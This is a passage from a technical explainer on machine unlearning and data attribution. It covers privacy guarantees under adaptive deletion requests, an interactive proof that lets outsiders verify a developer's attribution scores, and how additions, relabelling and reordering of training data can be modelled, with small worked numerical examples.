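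A second theorem shows that an unlearning method can reveal little enough in each release to satisfy the (ε, δ) guarantee, yet keep a hidden internal state that lets later releases reveal more, until an attacker can identify the deleted record. This particularly concerns data deletion schemes, because they keep using their auxiliary information after the deletion.

Chourasia and Shah's remedy is to keep no hidden state and to train with differential privacy, so that no published model reveals much about any record. Later requests can then depend only weakly on one person's data. If the deletion guarantee is ε₁ for requests fixed in advance, and each model has privacy level ε₂, the guarantee weakens to ε₁ + pε₂ when the requesters have seen p earlier models. With ε₁ = 0.1, ε₂ = 0.5 and ten models, the total is 5.1, a weak guarantee. They also prove that deletion requires some privacy for the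 remaining records if requests can depend on published models. A correct deletion prediction does not provide that privacy by itself.

### Checking an answer without the developer's computers

Even a perfect scheme is of little use to outsiders who have no reason to trust its owner. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, consider a developer who pays people in proportion to the attribution scores of their data. The developer could compute the correct scores, halve them all, and save half the money. These people can't check the scores by recomputing them, because that may take many thousands of training runs.

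An outsider with limited compute could retrain on some random subsets and measure how well the scores predict the results. But the error alone doesn't show how close the scores are to the best possible ones. An error of 0.22, for instance, might be the lowest that any additive scores can achieve, or the best scores might have an error of 0.022. Saunshi and colleagues' noise stability method lets the outsider compare the reported scores with the best ones without computing the best ones, but it takes on the order of 1/ε³ training runs for an accuracy of ε.

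Karchmer and colleagues move most of those runs to the developer, using an interactive proof. In this kind of protocol, a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover, and a false claim is likely to fail. Here it takes two messages and a final check:

1. The verifier sends the developer a list of random training subsets and the random seeds to use, and secretly marks some of them for checking.
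2. The developer trains a model on every subset and returns all the models along with the attribution scores.
3. The verifier repeats the marked runs and stops if any model differs. Otherwise, the verifier uses the returned models to estimate both the error of the scores and the smallest achievable error, and accepts if the two are within ε.

The list has on the order of log(1/δ)/ε³ subsets, where δ is the allowed chance of failure, and the verifier repeats on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² runs. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, the developer trains about 4,600 models for the protocol and the verifier about 460. Neither number grows with the size of the dataset, but the developer's work to compute the scores does grow with it.

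The checks work because the developer doesn't know which of the returned models are checked. If 1 percent of those models were false, 460 random checks would miss all of them only about 1 percent of the time. A developer could falsify a smaller share without being caught, but Karchmer and colleagues prove that the error estimate tolerates a small number of false results.

The guarantee covers the scores as a whole, so they can pass even if one person's score is unfairly wrong. If the data contain two copies of an example and each subset is a random half, reporting a score of zero for one copy raises the average squared error by 1/16 (about 0.06), so the false score could pass at ε = 0.1. Halving both scores adds only 0.03, and catching that would take roughly 5,000 retrainings by the verifier and 170,000 by the developer. The verifier also needs the training data, which developers often keep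 secret. Even honestly reported scores that pass are only the best additive ones, so they may still predict a particular deletion badly.

A single disputed prediction is easier to check than a full set of scores. An auditor with access to the data can retrain once without D, using the original seed, and compare the result with the developer's answer. To audit many answers, the auditor could retrain for a random sample of them. If 1 percent of the answers were false, 300 checks would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The artist would still have to trust the auditor, and a random audit would probably miss a single false answer about the artist's own case.

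### Changing the data in other ways

People also ask what would have happened with different training data. The weight formulation can express some of these changes. To allow for an addition, the developer includes a candidate example with a training weight of 0, so that it doesn't affect the original run, and later predicts the result of raising its weight to 1. For example, adding a 10 to the four numbers raises their mean from 2 to 3.6, while the first-order prediction is 4. An influence function can also handle a candidate found after training, because it only requires the gradient on that example, whereas Gunn's scheme requires the candidate during precomputation.

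Relabelling an example deletes it with its old label and adds it with its new one. The developer lists the example twice, with its old label at weight 1 and its new label at weight 0, and then swaps the weights. Changing one of the 4s to a 0 in this way gives a mean of 1. Chourasia and Shah treat every request as such a replacement, to keep the size of the dataset fixed. Listing examples this way requires a separate entry for each possible new label, which is manageable for ten image classes but not for every possible rewording of a sentence.

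Gunn's method applies to any computation built from additions and multiplications, so for small edits to a text or picture, the variables could be the word vectors or pixels instead of the weights. Stability with respect to the weights would not guarantee stability with respect to pixels, so someone would have to test the latter separately.

A single weight per example cannot express reordering, because the order of the data is part of the learning algorithm A. Suppose training starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number in turn. The order 0, 0, 4, 4 ends at 3, and the order 4, 4, 0, 0 ends at 0.75, though every weight is 1 in both runs. One can express a swap of two particular examples by giving each a second entry, with weight 0, at the other's position. Allowing every order of n examples would take n² weights, or a trillion for a million examples.

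Order matters for ordinary deletions too. Gunn keeps the batches fixed, so a deleted example leaves a gap in its batch, but a developer who retrains on the shortened file would normally move the later examples up. Suppose the four numbers form two batches, (0, 0) and (4, 4), and a run starts at 0 with steps of size 1/8 on the summed loss. If deleting the first 0 leaves a gap, the run ends at 2. If the other numbers move up, the batches become (0, 4) and (4), and the run ends at 1.75. Both models are trained without the deleted number, but a prediction that is exact for one is wrong for the other.
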